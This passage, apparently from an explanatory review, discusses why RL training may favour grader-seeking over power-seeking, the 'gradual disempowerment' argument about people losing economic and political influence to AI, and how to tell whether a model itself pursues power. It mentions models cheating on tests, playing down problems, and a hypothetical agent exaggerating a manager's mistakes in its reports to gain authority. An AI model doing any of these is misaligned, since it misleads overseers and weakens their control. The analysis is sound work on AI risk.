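*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose each round of training doubles the weight of every strategy that succeeds, and a trick specific to one kind of task starts with 1,000 times the weight of the general strategy "work out what the grader wants". If all 20 rounds use the same kind of task, both strategies double 20 times and the trick keeps its lead. If the rounds use 20 different kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick doubles only once. The general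 strategy still doubles 20 times, so it ends up with about 500 times the weight of any single trick.

In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels was enough to teach the agent to look for it. Varying the tasks works less well here because the grader determines the reward in every task, so following the grader will be rewarded in any new task too.

By the same reasoning, power-seeking would spread if it often led to reward during training. Some forms of it could, since an agent that obtains extra permissions may finish more tasks. But most training tasks give a model little opportunity to gain lasting power, so training can rarely reinforce a general desire for it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models, such as cheating on tests and playing down problems, as increasingly aimed at scoring well but "still somewhat incoherent". "It wants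 to score well" predicts this kind of misbehaviour better than "it wants power".

No model has seized power so far, but this is weak evidence about what models want. In Summerfield and colleagues' terms, models may simply lack the capability. A model that couldn't carry out a takeover would pose little risk of one whether or not it wanted power, but that risk could grow as models become more capable.

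### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of society even if no AI system tries to take it. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people can deliberately influence them, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because these institutions depend on people to do the work. A government that needs its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to keep them healthy and educated even when they have little say.

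AI could weaken both kinds of influence. If AI systems can do most jobs better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human workers or close human oversight will lose business to its rivals. Strikes give workers less leverage if AI can replace them. Companies and workers may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes people even less competitive. All of this could happen without any AI system wanting it, and the managers who automate may regret it.

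Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' share of national income in the United States had stayed at around 60% for over a century. Suppose total income is 100, of which wages make up 60. AI then raises total income to 400, but wages fall to 10% of it, or 40, so people who live on their wages are poorer. If the government also gives them 80 from taxes on AI companies, their income is 120, twice what it was, but their share of the total has fallen from 60% to 30%.

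These people live well on the government's payments but have less influence over what the economy produces, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Without the payments, they could slide into absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The payments depend on a government that now gets most of its revenue from AI companies and needs its citizens less. The companies can spend part of their profits lobbying for lower taxes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect a loss of influence in one area to cause losses in others.

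Their argument has the same structure as Critch's production web, in which competition leads to much the same result whichever companies take part. Their argument also gives a reason the benefits might not reach people, which is that institutions have looked after people partly because they needed them.

### Whether people would let it happen

An obvious reply is that people would notice and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the pressures reinforce each other: people might turn to politics to protect their economic power while companies are using their wealth to influence politics. But this does not show that people would fail. Voters would keep their formal power for some time after losing their jobs, and mass unemployment would give them a strong reason to use it. Honest AI advisers could also warn governments early, as critics of the production web pointed out.

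Another reply is that the AI companies would still have human owners. If the machines are obedient, the owners can decide what to produce, and a society in which everyone owned shares could remain prosperous and in charge. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owners could supervise work that is too fast and complex for people to follow. Their objection is weaker if the machines really are obedient, because owners of large companies already rely on managers whose daily decisions they never see. Competition remains a problem, because owners who tell their machines to put people first may earn less and fall behind owners who do not. How quickly this happens depends on how much it costs to look after people, as in the savings example earlier.

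The disagreement is partly about what it means to be in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could remain in control without directing every AI system, as long as they could still do both. They could also lose control without any AI system gaining it. If unreliable software disrupted the food supply, people would be less able to feed themselves, but the software would not have become more powerful in any useful sense.

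### From lost influence to motives, and from good models to a good society

AI systems can come to make more and more decisions without wanting power. The purchasing agent could have received its budget from an ambitious executive or a company in a hurry. To infer that the model wanted power, we would need signs that it was itself working towards control. For example, it might exaggerate the manager's mistakes in its reports, but stop once it learned that the budget would go to another program instead.

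The opposite mistake is to infer from the good behaviour of each model that society as a whole is safe. If researchers repeated Højmark and colleagues' tests on every model in use and found that all of them followed their operators' wishes, that would be strong evidence against the first reading of "AI seeks power" but not against the other two. The executive could still use the agent to get around people who refuse, and the hurried company could still hand over its budget. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

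Comparing organisations could help show which reading fits a particular handover. Suppose a water company with no competitors and an online shop with many use the same purchasing agent. If competition is responsible for the handover, the shop should give the agent more authority, and sooner. If executives are using the agent to gain power, its authority should grow most where they face resistance from their staff. If the model is pursuing power, we should expect it to push for more authority in both organisations, even where the executives do not want it to have more and no competitor is forcing them to grant it.
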